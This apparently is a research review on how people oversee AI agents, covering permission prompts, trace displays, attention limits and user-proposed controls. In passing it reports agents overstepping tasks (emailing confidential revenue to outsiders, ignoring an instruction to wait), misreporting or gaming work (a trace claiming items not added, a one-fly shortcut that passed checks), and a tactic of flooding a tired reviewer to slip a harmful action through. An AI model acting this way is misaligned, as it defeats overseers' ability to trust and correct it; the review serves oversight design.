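In both versions, people spent most of their time waiting for the agent, so much of the time saved was waiting time rather than effort. The checks also became easier. People made more of them, but each took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps.

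Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks, seven preferred one check at the end, and two had no preference. Most (81%) agreed that checking along the way reduced errors, but this is an opinion. The planted mistakes were the same under both schedules, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how often people caught them. The experiment is good evidence that well-placed checks save time when an agent often goes wrong, but it doesn't show that they help people catch more mistakes.

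### One approval, with a boundary

Someone who approves the same harmless action ten times would reasonably want to stop being asked. The usual "Always Allow" button stops the requests, but it often allows much more than that action. *Options, Not Clicks* describes ConLeash, a program that runs between an agent and its tools and limits what each approval covers.

Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about prices, and the agent wants to search for a price list. An ordinary "Always Allow" may let it search the whole computer from then on. ConLeash offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only in the sales folder. If the user picks that, the program records where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive and what the tool does with it. A later call runs without a prompt only if it passes on all four:

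allowed = source inside the boundary AND destination inside AND data no more sensitive AND no new kind of action

The agent can search the sales folder again without asking. A search of the user's home folder is blocked because the user hasn't approved that folder, and deleting a price list is blocked because the user approved only reading. In both cases the user gets a new prompt and can widen the boundary or refuse. For an email with an attachment, the user chooses which files and which recipients to allow, so permission to send a brochure to one customer doesn't let the agent send the payroll to a stranger.

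Yan's program labelled each tool as a whole, whereas ConLeash labels each call, so it can separate a tool's harmless uses from its risky ones. A language model assigns the labels and ordinary code compares them, so a wrong label can still lead to a wrong decision. In tests, labelling took 4.69 seconds per call, or nearly half a minute for a six-call errand. Storing labels in advance could remove most of this delay.

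The researchers replayed 50 work sessions from six developers and found 291 calls that crossed a boundary the developer had approved. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, and an ordinary "Always Allow" flagged none. This shows that ConLeash applies its own definition of a crossing well, but a user may still want a call that crosses a boundary.

Sixteen people then compared ConLeash with ordinary prompts. In four of the six tasks, the agent started normally and then went too far. In one, it emailed a project update to the right colleagues, then sent confidential revenue figures to two outsiders.

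The boundaries made people more willing to choose "Always Allow", and 41.9% of calls ran under a permission they had already given. All but one participant preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. Participants also rated how comfortable they felt that later actions would stay within what they intended. The median was 5 out of 5 for ConLeash and 3 for ordinary prompts.

The cookie studies showed that comfort is weak evidence of safety, and the reported results don't include how often people refused when the agent went too far. But the boundary can still help people who don't read carefully. Before the experiment, 13 of the 16 participants said they sometimes chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. A narrow permission limits the damage from that habit, unless the user also clicks the widest option without reading it.

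ConLeash also lets users set limits in ordinary language. In three further tasks, each participant typed a limit, such as keeping a tax document private, and then worked with a real agent. The program enforced 45 of the 48 limits. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. A human assistant would understand that instruction, but the program can't enforce it unless someone specifies which files count as photos.

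### Attention as a limited budget

All three designs leave some decisions to the user, and their makers hope that people will decide more carefully when they have fewer decisions to make. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this idea without human participants, using a simulated reviewer whose attention runs out.

Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, needing approval or forbidden. An automated guard then either let each action run or sent it to the reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action after *n* reviews was:

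r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the number of reviews the simulated person can do before tiring. If C is 25, they catch every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but only half after 50 reviews and one in five from 65 onwards.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
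| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, the person protects better when given fewer actions to review. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a harmful action among harmless ones. With a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless requests were enough to get the harmful one through 40% of the time.

This result follows from the assumption that attention falls steeply, as Turan acknowledges, so it isn't evidence that attention does. The 64–72% figure also depends on a guard that was poor at telling safe actions from dangerous ones. A better guard could send the reviewer far fewer actions.

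Anthropic's developers missed most of the planted commands even early in a session, and fewer prompts wouldn't have helped them understand each command. In Yan's experiment, automated review reduced the number of prompts people saw, but they didn't block a larger share of the overreaches, though the session may have been too short for anyone to tire. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends saving human attention for selected cases, but its author has not measured reviewers' time or attention and calls the benefit "a design claim".

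### What a newcomer has to learn first

Scheduled checks require the least knowledge of the controls, because the user has no settings to choose and doesn't have to remember to look. The user still has to recognise a mistake, which is easy with a wrong item in a shopping basket but hard with a tax form they have never filled in. To suit a beginner, the checks can start out frequent, in case the agent is unreliable, and become less frequent as it proves reliable. Someone who considers shopping a simple job may find the early checks annoying, even though agents often made mistakes with it.

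With ConLeash, a newcomer has to understand the boundary before choosing it, which means knowing what else is in the sales folder and guessing what the agent will need next. Most people would find recipients and prices easier to understand than folders, so an agent that books rides might offer "this taxi company, up to €60, for this trip". The words "Always Allow" also look familiar but here mean "always, within this boundary". Misunderstanding them is fairly harmless, because someone who expects the usual meaning will just get a prompt they thought they had switched off.

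Users of a permission predictor have to understand that it will use their answers to decide later requests, and know where to correct a mistake, even though it seems to require no learning. It is also least accurate in the first few days, when users are least likely to notice its mistakes. If it asks whenever it is unsure, it will be safer for beginners but save them little attention.

There is little evidence about actual beginners. Seven of the 48 people who tried the scheduled checks had never used an agent, but Zhou and colleagues don't report those seven people's results separately. Nine of the 16 people who tried ConLeash used AI assistants every day.

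## Watching an agent work and checking what it did

Scheduled checks help only if the user can recognise a mistake from what the agent shows. Most agents show a trace, a record of their steps, usually with summaries and screenshots. Traces can be very long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

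In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make traces easier to check. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents. Their final design made people more confident, but it didn't help them catch more wrong answers.

### What people missed in the original display

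The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works with websites, code and files. Its users see a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. They can also watch the browser live, take it over, and approve actions that can't be reversed.

In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once, since people often want to do something else while an agent works. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task.

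The aquarium errors were easy to miss. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington state, and residency affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

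The trace could also be wrong. One participant read that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket contained only two. Reading the trace more carefully wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

### Three summaries and a redesign

The second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, and a "citation" display gave a short justification of the answer with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different questions, so some of this difference may be due to how hard the questions were.

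People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent visited the right website but not that the agent misread the page.

For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace. Users could click on a requirement to see the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it.

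Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the original display and four with the redesign. Half of the answers were wrong. They could search the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. Some of the counts below follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original display | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
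| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with both displays. Accuracy was slightly higher with the redesign because of two right answers that people rejected only with the original display. They caught errors about 41 seconds faster with the redesign, but the 95% confidence interval for this difference includes zero. People were more confident after missing an error with the redesign. This is the only difference whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does, with 11 judgements for each display.

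The confidence ratings suggest that the redesign also removed a useful warning. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than those who accepted a right one, and their doubt could have prompted them to look again. With the redesign, people were about equally sure whether the answer they accepted was right or wrong.

### Ticks, hidden assumptions and changing standards

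Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the green ticks may have caused some of this misplaced confidence. The researchers added the ticks by hand but followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the requirement still got a tick, which looked like the result of an independent check.

People also tended to check whatever was easy, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant pointed out that they could verify particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. A list of the agent's actions doesn't help much with this, because it leaves out the sources the agent never consulted.

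Many of the agent's assumptions depended on how a website was built. It assumed the family lived in Washington when using a Seattle museum's website, which listed all prices on one page, but assumed they didn't when using the aquarium's, where residents had to tick a box. The agent apparently chose the easier option each time, and a user who saw only the final price would have had no reason to suspect this. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether automated monitors can find important choices that an agent never showed its user.

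Listing such choices afterwards is a sensible compromise between asking about each one and hiding them all. Participants liked the lists but thought they would be more useful in everyday life than in the study. They were judging other people's questions, each with one accepted answer, so they couldn't compare the assumptions with their own family or budget. The experiment may therefore underestimate the value of the lists, the most useful part of the redesign.

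In real errands, people also change their minds about what counts as correct. One person in the first study noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Others added items to their order after seeing the menu. Three people noticed that aquarium prices varied by day, and each wanted to use a different price, either the average, the highest or the weekend one. A tick showing that the agent met the original request doesn't help someone who now wants something else.

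Participants could also do the task themselves in the browser, and many did. This may have hidden a difference between the displays, since people in a hurry would rely more on what the agent shows them.

### Supervising Operator on manipulative pages

Watching an agent while it works might let people stop mistakes they would otherwise find too late. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 websites modelled on popular shops, social networks and video services. Each site contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked or an extra item slipped into the basket. The 22 participants didn't know the study was about manipulation. Each did eight tasks alone and supervised the agent Operator on the other eight.

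The supervision was simulated. Participants watched a recording of Operator at work, with its written plan in one panel and its screen in another. They could pause the video, and the researchers counted letting it play as approval and skipping it as disagreement. So someone who did nothing was counted as approving everything, unlike with a permission prompt. Participants also couldn't correct one step and let Operator continue.

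Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their detailed results show an improvement in only ten. In another four, everyone avoided the manipulation both alone and when supervising, and in the other two, supervisors did worse. Averaged across the tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when supervising. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so the results for single tasks are imprecise.

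Operator deserves some of the credit. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five tell us more about what human supervisors add:

| Manipulation | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
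| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

On average, people avoided these five manipulations 33% of the time when acting alone and 54% when supervising Operator. Participants nearly always examined Operator's actions when it asked for confirmation, so these requests may have helped more than the chance to watch. They didn't help with registration, perhaps because people are used to creating accounts and saw nothing wrong with it.

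Supervisors also avoided manipulation by giving up. They often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them even if they hadn't noticed the manipulation. Giving up had no consequences for them in the experiment, but a real customer would have to start again or go without the purchase.

### Divided and narrowed attention

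Eight participants described switching between Operator's two panels, the plan and the screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice. One saw it select a product and assumed that product was the cheapest. Working out the agent's reasons leaves users less time to look for tricks on the page.

Supervisors also looked at less of each website. Several considered only the item Operator had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted Operator's choice of bin bags, then returned to the website and realised the bags might be too small. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, people answered no in 66% of the supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did alone.

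This narrower focus is sometimes harmless. For example, a false claim that a product is nearly sold out does no damage if nobody considers buying it. But a supervisor who sees only the chosen bin bags can't tell whether Operator missed better ones. Telling people to watch more closely wouldn't solve this, because they would still be looking at the product the agent picked.

Participants were happy to let Operator fill in forms and look for settings, but they wanted to choose products themselves. One asked for the three best options before deciding. That would let the user compare products, though the agent would still choose which three they saw.

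### PrivWeb hides the data first

In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built an add-on that removes private information from a web page before the agent sees it. They had first interviewed 15 agent users, many of whom didn't know what their agents collected.

When the agent requests the contents of a page, PrivWeb passes the text to a small language model on the user's computer. The model looks for 13 kinds of private information, including names, addresses and health details. PrivWeb removes whatever the model finds from the copy the agent receives, and highlights it on the user's screen for about three seconds. For financial information, identity numbers, online identities and email addresses, it also pauses the agent until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny". Other items stay hidden unless the user releases them in a side panel.

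This default protects people who aren't paying attention, but only if the model recognises the information. In a test with 2,189 private items, the model's average accuracy was 75.4%. It scored 100% on financial information but only 72.5% on identity numbers and 71.1% on online identities, two of the kinds that are supposed to pause the agent. If PrivWeb misses an item, the agent can read it, and the user sees no highlight and may assume there was nothing to hide. A larger model scored 82.1%, but using it would require sending the data to another company's computers.

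Fourteen people then tried three versions: the full add-on, one that highlighted private data but didn't let people control it, and one with neither feature. They used each version for two tasks, such as downloading receipts for student fees. People felt significantly better protected with the full version than with either of the others, and 13 of the 14 preferred it.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements don't establish their claims that PrivWeb strengthens people's sense of control and reduces mental effort. Ratings of control didn't differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.06), and ratings of effort were very similar (p = 0.80). With only 14 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in control. It also recorded how protected people felt but didn't measure how much private data reached the agent during their tasks.

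The version without controls frustrated people significantly more than the full version. One participant said of its warnings, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all." In the chain of five conditions, this version showed people the problem but gave them no way to refuse.

The full version let people correct the model by clicking on anything it had missed, but they seldom did. Zhang and colleagues think this was because constant checking was too much work and people assumed the agent needed the information. PrivWeb therefore protects people mainly by hiding information automatically. Its questions can still help if the user understands them. People could judge a request labelled "Tsinghua University personal transcript", but some notices contained web code that they couldn't interpret.

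### What a biologist sees in the same trace

Specialist knowledge can make a trace much more useful. Passi and Singh spent time with a computational biology team that was testing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on routine laboratory analyses. The team ran the agents, then examined their results and traces.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results across the group, but it used the data from only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the team at first thought the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A reader who didn't know why each fly had to be counted could have seen the same steps and thought them reasonable, as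 people did with the flowcharts.

The biologists also knew which small part of the work to check. Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, Ryo can tell without reading the agent's log that something has already gone wrong.

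Even this check can miss a mistake. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot still looks plausible. Ryo knew about this danger because he understood how the data moved between the programs.

Passi and Singh argue that oversight requires knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention, and that agent makers concentrate on the last two. A pause button is easier to build than a clear account of what the agent did. They suggest giving experts detailed traces and novices alerts and simpler summaries. That seems reasonable, but they didn't compare the two groups, and the green ticks in Magentic-UI's redesign show how a simple summary can mislead. The biologists also had an accepted answer to compare with the agent's, unlike someone who asks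 an agent to look up a price.

### When seeing more leads to better decisions

Knowledge of the task often matters more than knowledge of agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes made errors the supplied tests didn't catch. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of these hidden errors, intermediate ones 39.1% and beginners 16.7%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result fits the laboratory fieldwork.

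In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden error, participants checked the code beyond running the supplied tests, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have revealed the error. In one task, the program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example showed nothing wrong, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have produced a balance other than zero. Five times, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the error but misread it.

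Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many had relied on the passing tests, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct. Dissanayake and colleagues had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions, but this general warning evidently wasn't enough. A message that nobody had tested refunds might have worked better, because people would have known what to try.

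A display is most likely to improve a decision when it shows something the user can compare with what they already know. A family from Seattle would need no technical skill to immediately see the mistake in "Assumes you don't live in Washington". Ryo's leg plot works the same way for someone who knows how flies walk. Ticks, passing tests and orderly lists of steps mainly suggest that the work is sound, so they can make people more confident without giving them a new way to find mistakes. People new to agents may be especially easy to reassure, since some of Operator's first users didn't recognise that it had stopped working.

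Users also can't make up for everything they don't know by looking longer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise computer-using agents. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected how well they corrected them. This is a reason to hide an identity number from the agent by default, as PrivWeb tries to do, and to save the user's attention for facts they can judge. For the airport ride, those facts are the pickup time, the price and whether the user still needs the car. All three fit on one line that the user can read before the agent books.

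## What people ask for when they have to imagine the controls

Designers built most of the controls described so far and then tested them on users. Another approach is to ask people what oversight they want before building anything. But someone who has never supervised an agent has to base their answer on things they already know, such as phone settings, approval boxes and human assistants. Their requests may therefore reflect those experiences more than their needs.

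### Imaginary animals with familiar parts

Some of the best evidence that people base what they imagine on what they already know comes from drawings of animals. In experiments published in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to draw creatures that might live on another planet. Most of the creatures had features typical of Earth animals, such as eyes, legs and matching left and right sides, even when Ward asked people to use their wildest imagination.

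People who said they started from a particular Earth animal drew less inventive creatures. That doesn't show that thinking of a real animal held them back, because less creative people may be more likely to start from one. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, dealt with this problem by controlling which examples people saw.

Ninety-four students had 20 minutes to draw as many new creatures as they could, and another 20 minutes to do the same for new toys. Before each task, about half the students studied three examples for 90 seconds. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail. The example toys all had a ball and electronics, and involved a lot of physical activity. The table gives the average share of a student's designs that had each feature.

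| Feature | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Creature has a tail | 15% | 37% |
| Creature has antennae | 5% | 17% |
| Creature has four legs | 14% | 19% |
| Toy uses a ball | 11% | 31% |
| Toy involves a lot of activity | 23% | 39% |
| Toy uses electronics | 30% | 35% |

The small differences for four legs and electronics could easily be due to chance. Both groups produced about three designs per task, so the examples changed what students drew without giving them more ideas. In later experiments, spending 23 minutes on something else before drawing didn't significantly weaken the effect. Telling students to make their designs very different from the examples didn't weaken it either, so they probably weren't copying on purpose.

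Professional designers do this too. In 1991, Jansson and Smith reported "design fixation" among engineers working on spill-proof cups and measuring devices for blind people. Those who had seen an example reused its features, even when the instructions told them not to.

*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that many of these experiments themselves prompt the familiar answers, because the word "animal" brings Earth animals to mind. Its experiment used abstract shapes to reduce this problem. Interviews about agents have the same problem, since "assistant" suggests an employee and "permission" suggests a pop-up on a phone.

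### From drawings to controls

Nobody in these experiments designed controls for an agent, so it is an inference that people imagine them in the same way. The tasks also differ, because the students were supposed to produce something new, while a person who will depend on an agent has good reason to want a stop button they already understand. Someone who asks for a familiar control may therefore have been unable to think of an alternative, or may have thought of several and preferred the one they knew.

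Showing people some alternatives first may not settle which it is. If the drawing experiments are a guide, people will then ask for whatever they have just seen. An interviewer could get around this by recording what people want, then showing them some designs and asking again. None of the agent studies below did this.

### What Apple's employees asked for

*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists things to consider when designing agents that click and type on a screen as a person would. Researchers from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University reviewed nine existing agents, added some ideas of their own and revised the list with eight practitioners. The final version has 21 topics, illustrated by 55 features such as pausing the agent, seeing its plan and returning to an earlier step.

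They then watched 20 of the company's employees use what looked like an agent, though a researcher in another room was moving the mouse. Half the tasks went smoothly at first and then became awkward. On a holiday rental site, for example, the agent found several places called Springfield, searched repeatedly without progress for a waterfront home under $500 a night, and chose the wrong dates.

The researchers sorted 612 remarks from these sessions into their 21 topics without adding any. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because a topic as broad as "user intervention during agent execution" can hold almost any idea for interrupting an agent. The participants had also used agents, read about them or watched demonstrations, and the chat window in front of them had an interrupt button.

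Participants clearly based some of their requests on things they already knew about. One compared the agent to a personal assistant, who would know which city their employer was in. Another wanted to choose which data the agent could see, as people do when they download an app.

But participants also asked for controls they hadn't seen. One said the interrupt button was "definitely not enough" for someone who wasn't watching the screen. Another wanted to see the agent's decisions as a branching tree, so they could send the agent back to one fork without starting again. Participants also suggested that an agent could detect whether its user was paying attention, then ask more questions if so and make more low-risk decisions itself if not.

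Participants broadly agreed that they would want to see more of an agent's work on a website they didn't know. One said they would want the agent to register a bus card step by step, even though little was at stake, because they had never done it themselves. Seeing more of the work may not protect first-time users much because, unlike the biologists who checked their agents' analyses, they don't know what correct work looks like.

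For *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) showed 12 people slides of existing agents and asked after each example which features they would like. This works well for getting opinions on existing designs, but it doesn't reliably show what people would have asked for without the slides.

### A blank box and a menu

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI and let them answer in their own words. Each person was given nine tasks from different parts of life, such as travel, money and health, and chose how much of each task they would want an AI system to do. They chose "none" in 16.0% of cases, "the entire amount" in 15.0%, and something in between in the rest. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over mental health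 and emotional support.

Anyone who chose more than "none" then described how they wanted the system to do the task. Of the 2,156 answers the researchers could classify, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration and 48.0% asked the system to do the work itself. Many asked for both. Only 8.8%, or about 190 answers, explicitly kept the right to review, approve, choose or override. One person wanted the system to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

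Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want to delegate much of the work while keeping some involvement, oversight or final say. Their figures are better evidence that people want involvement than that they want the final say. But the question was about how the system should do the task, so people may have taken for granted that they could stop it. It also left out the most reluctant cases, in which people wanted no automation at all.

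In Yan's experiment, by contrast, people chose rules from a menu of three, and 81% of the rules they chose were "Ask me first". The two studies asked about different things, so the gap doesn't measure the menu's effect. But it suggests that many people who readily choose approval from a list wouldn't think to mention it in a blank box. A company might conclude that few of its customers want to approve anything if it relied on the blank box, or that nearly all of them do if it relied on the menu.

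People who had already used AI for a task also wanted it to do slightly more of that task, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4, after adjustment for trust and other factors. They may have grown comfortable with AI by using it, or they may have tried it because they already liked the idea. Wheeler and colleagues don't report whether these people also asked for different controls.

### Managing an agent like a colleague

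An agent that works for hours needs fuller instructions than one that books a taxi. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals who were early users of AI to write two briefs for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system.

Participants gave the colleague a goal and left room for judgement, but they gave the AI much more detailed instructions because they expected it to follow the words of a request and miss the purpose. One participant assumed that an AI would "just steamroll right ahead" and wondered how to make it stop. Their brief for the AI repeated everything in the brief for the colleague, then added rules for checking in. The AI had to report at least once a day on what it had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next, and it had to ask straight away if it was uncertain.

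These are sensible rules for a new employee. A daily report suits someone who works at roughly the same pace as their manager, but an agent could finish the project, or take it badly off course, before the first report is due. Some participants also wrote "tripwires", conditions under which the AI had to stop and ask. Tripwires suit an agent better because they depend on what it is doing rather than on the time of day.

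Nobody tested whether an AI given the briefs would obey either kind of rule, and Summer Yue's typed instruction to wait didn't stop her agent from going ahead. A manager can usually assume that a colleague will remember an agreement to check in. People who assume the same of agents may believe they have set up a control when they have only made a request.

The study's method may have encouraged people to compare agents with employees, since everyone also had to write for a colleague. Still, a few people took advantage of the differences by having several agents compete on the same problem, which would waste a lot of time if the agents were people. Petridis and colleagues also propose a quick test run of the whole project to reveal problems before the real work begins.

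### Cleaning up after sharing

In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) tried to learn about people's problems before suggesting solutions. They interviewed 12 people who worried about the personal information they had given to apps. They didn't ask about AI agents, partly to avoid narrowing the range of ideas too early.

The interviewees described doing a lot of manual work to protect their privacy. Two posted pictures at misleading times so that nobody could tell where they were then. One photographed her child from behind, and another cleared the browser after using someone else's computer. When they wished for better controls, they usually wanted stronger versions of features they knew, such as a complete block on another user or the right to use a false name. One wanted companies to delete personal information after a set time.

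Xu and Li then came up with 20 ideas of their own for agents and turned them into nine short picture stories. In each story, someone has a privacy problem and an agent solves it. Another 116 people each rated and ranked three of the stories. In the table, "full" autonomy means the agent acts without supervision, "half" means the user confirms key decisions, and "none" means the agent only informs or advises.

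| Rank | What the agent does | When | Autonomy | Median effectiveness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds public information about the user and suggests ways to stay anonymous | After sharing | Half | 4 |
| 2 | Updates old posts as the user's preferences change | After | Full | 4 |
| 3 | Deletes past inputs at set intervals | After | Full | 4 |
| 4 | Learns who should see which posts, and shares them accordingly | Before | Full | 4 |
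| 5 | Summarises what the user has shared across apps | After | None | 3 |
| 6 | Suggests privacy settings for each platform and audience | Before | None | 3 |
| 7 | Explains the privacy risks of apps | Before | None | 4 |
| 8 | Edits text and obscures pictures | Before | Half | 4 |
| 9 | Simulates other people's privacy preferences | Before | Half | 4 |

The three highest-ranked options all clean up after sharing, with half or full autonomy. Xu and Li estimate that people would prefer the first option to the lowest-ranked one 80% of the time, and would prefer either the second or the third to it 75% of the time.

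I think the evidence that people prefer cleaning up is more convincing than the evidence that they prefer autonomy. Ideas with half autonomy came first, eighth and ninth, so autonomy alone can't explain the order. The winning idea mostly offers suggestions, so it sounds more like an adviser than an agent that acts. The nine ideas also do quite different things, so people may have been choosing between problems rather than levels of control.

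The study can't show whether seeing the stories changed what people could want, because nobody recorded the 116 people's wishes beforehand. Xu and Li told them they were free to criticise the ideas, but every story ended with the agent succeeding. The stories can't have created the need to clean up, since the interviewees were already cleaning up by hand. But they probably supplied the idea of handing the job to an agent, which was deliberately left out of the interviews.

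A story with a happy ending also leaves out the risks people would have to weigh. The third-ranked agent deletes things without supervision, yet only five of the 35 people who wrote rules in Yan's experiment let their assistant delete anything automatically. A story about an agent that erased the wrong photographs might have ranked lower. Some of the 116 noticed risks anyway, and one pointed out that a hacked agent would expose all of a person's important data at once.

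### Which requests were new?

The table sorts eight of the requests from these studies by how closely they resemble a control people already know. The sorting is a matter of judgement, especially in the middle rows.

| Request | Study | Closest familiar control |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a payment or appointment first | Cheng and colleagues; Wheeler and colleagues | Confirmation box |
| Choose which apps and data the agent can use | Cheng and colleagues | Phone permissions |
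| Delete personal information after a set time | Xu and Li | Automatic deletion settings |
| Report every day | Petridis and colleagues | A colleague's check-ins |
| Show proof that a subscription has ended | Wheeler and colleagues | Receipt |
| Return to one decision and take another branch | Cheng and colleagues | Undo, extended to the agent's choices |
| Ask more when the user is watching | Cheng and colleagues | None |
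| Have several agents compete | Petridis and colleagues | None |

Most of the requests copy familiar controls, as the drawing experiments suggest they would. The three most original requests came from people who already knew something about agents, and two of those came up while people were watching an agent work. Perhaps people need a particular frustration to think of a new control. Someone who has just seen an agent make a mistake, for example, has a reason to want a way to return to the point where it went wrong. But the people who made these requests also worked in technology or were early users of AI, so they may have been unusually good at inventing controls.

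A new control isn't necessarily better than a copy of a familiar one. An agent that asks fewer questions when nobody is watching would make more decisions alone when nobody could stop it. That is acceptable only if the agent can reliably tell which decisions are low-risk. Requiring proof that a subscription has ended is an old idea, but anyone can check the proof, and it would show when an agent had wrongly reported success.

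### Trust that comes from taking part

If people can't say in advance what they need, designers could involve them for longer and let them react to a working agent and correct it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) did this with 12 people in the UK. Each helped shape an agent to represent their preferences about home energy use, a subject few people have settled views on.

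Participants first answered a survey about their values, personality and household. A language model turned each participant's answers into a personal description, which the participant corrected and tested in an interview of about an hour. The participant and the agent then separately answered questions about five situations, such as when to charge an electric car.

Most participants came to feel that their agent represented them well, and some felt that it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when participants and agents answered separately, their agreement was mixed, and the agents' answers were more decisive, more abstract and much more alike than the participants' own. Fell warns that taking part can act as an "overtrust engine", because people trust an agent they have helped to make and so have less reason to look for its mistakes.

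At the start, all the participants preferred an agent that would give advice and act only with explicit permission, but some expected to allow it more independence once it had earned their trust. If an hour of correcting a description is enough for people to trust the agent, they may stop requiring permission before they have any good evidence that it chooses as they would.

The study is small, and no comparison group received a finished agent without helping to shape it, so it can't show how much of the trust came from taking part and how much from reading a flattering or accurate description. Some of the disagreements may also have arisen because people were still making up their minds about energy. Even so, Fell's separate questionnaire is a better test of an agent than its user's satisfaction, and it is easy enough to repeat before giving the agent any new freedom.

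### The missing experiment

People may ask for approval boxes because those are the controls they know, but this is still a guess. None of these studies varied how familiar people were with a control and then measured which controls they proposed. Cheng and colleagues recorded participants' remarks about unfamiliar websites, and Wheeler and colleagues recorded who had used AI for a task before, but neither study varied familiarity experimentally.

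The drawing experiments could easily be adapted to test whether people mainly ask for controls they already know. Participants would first list the controls they want for an agent that runs errands. The researchers would then randomly assign them to practise with ordinary approval boxes, practise with something unusual such as the branching tree, or do an unrelated task. Everyone would then write a second list. If people do mainly ask for what they know, the second lists should differ between the groups, and the tree should appear mostly in the lists of people who had used it.

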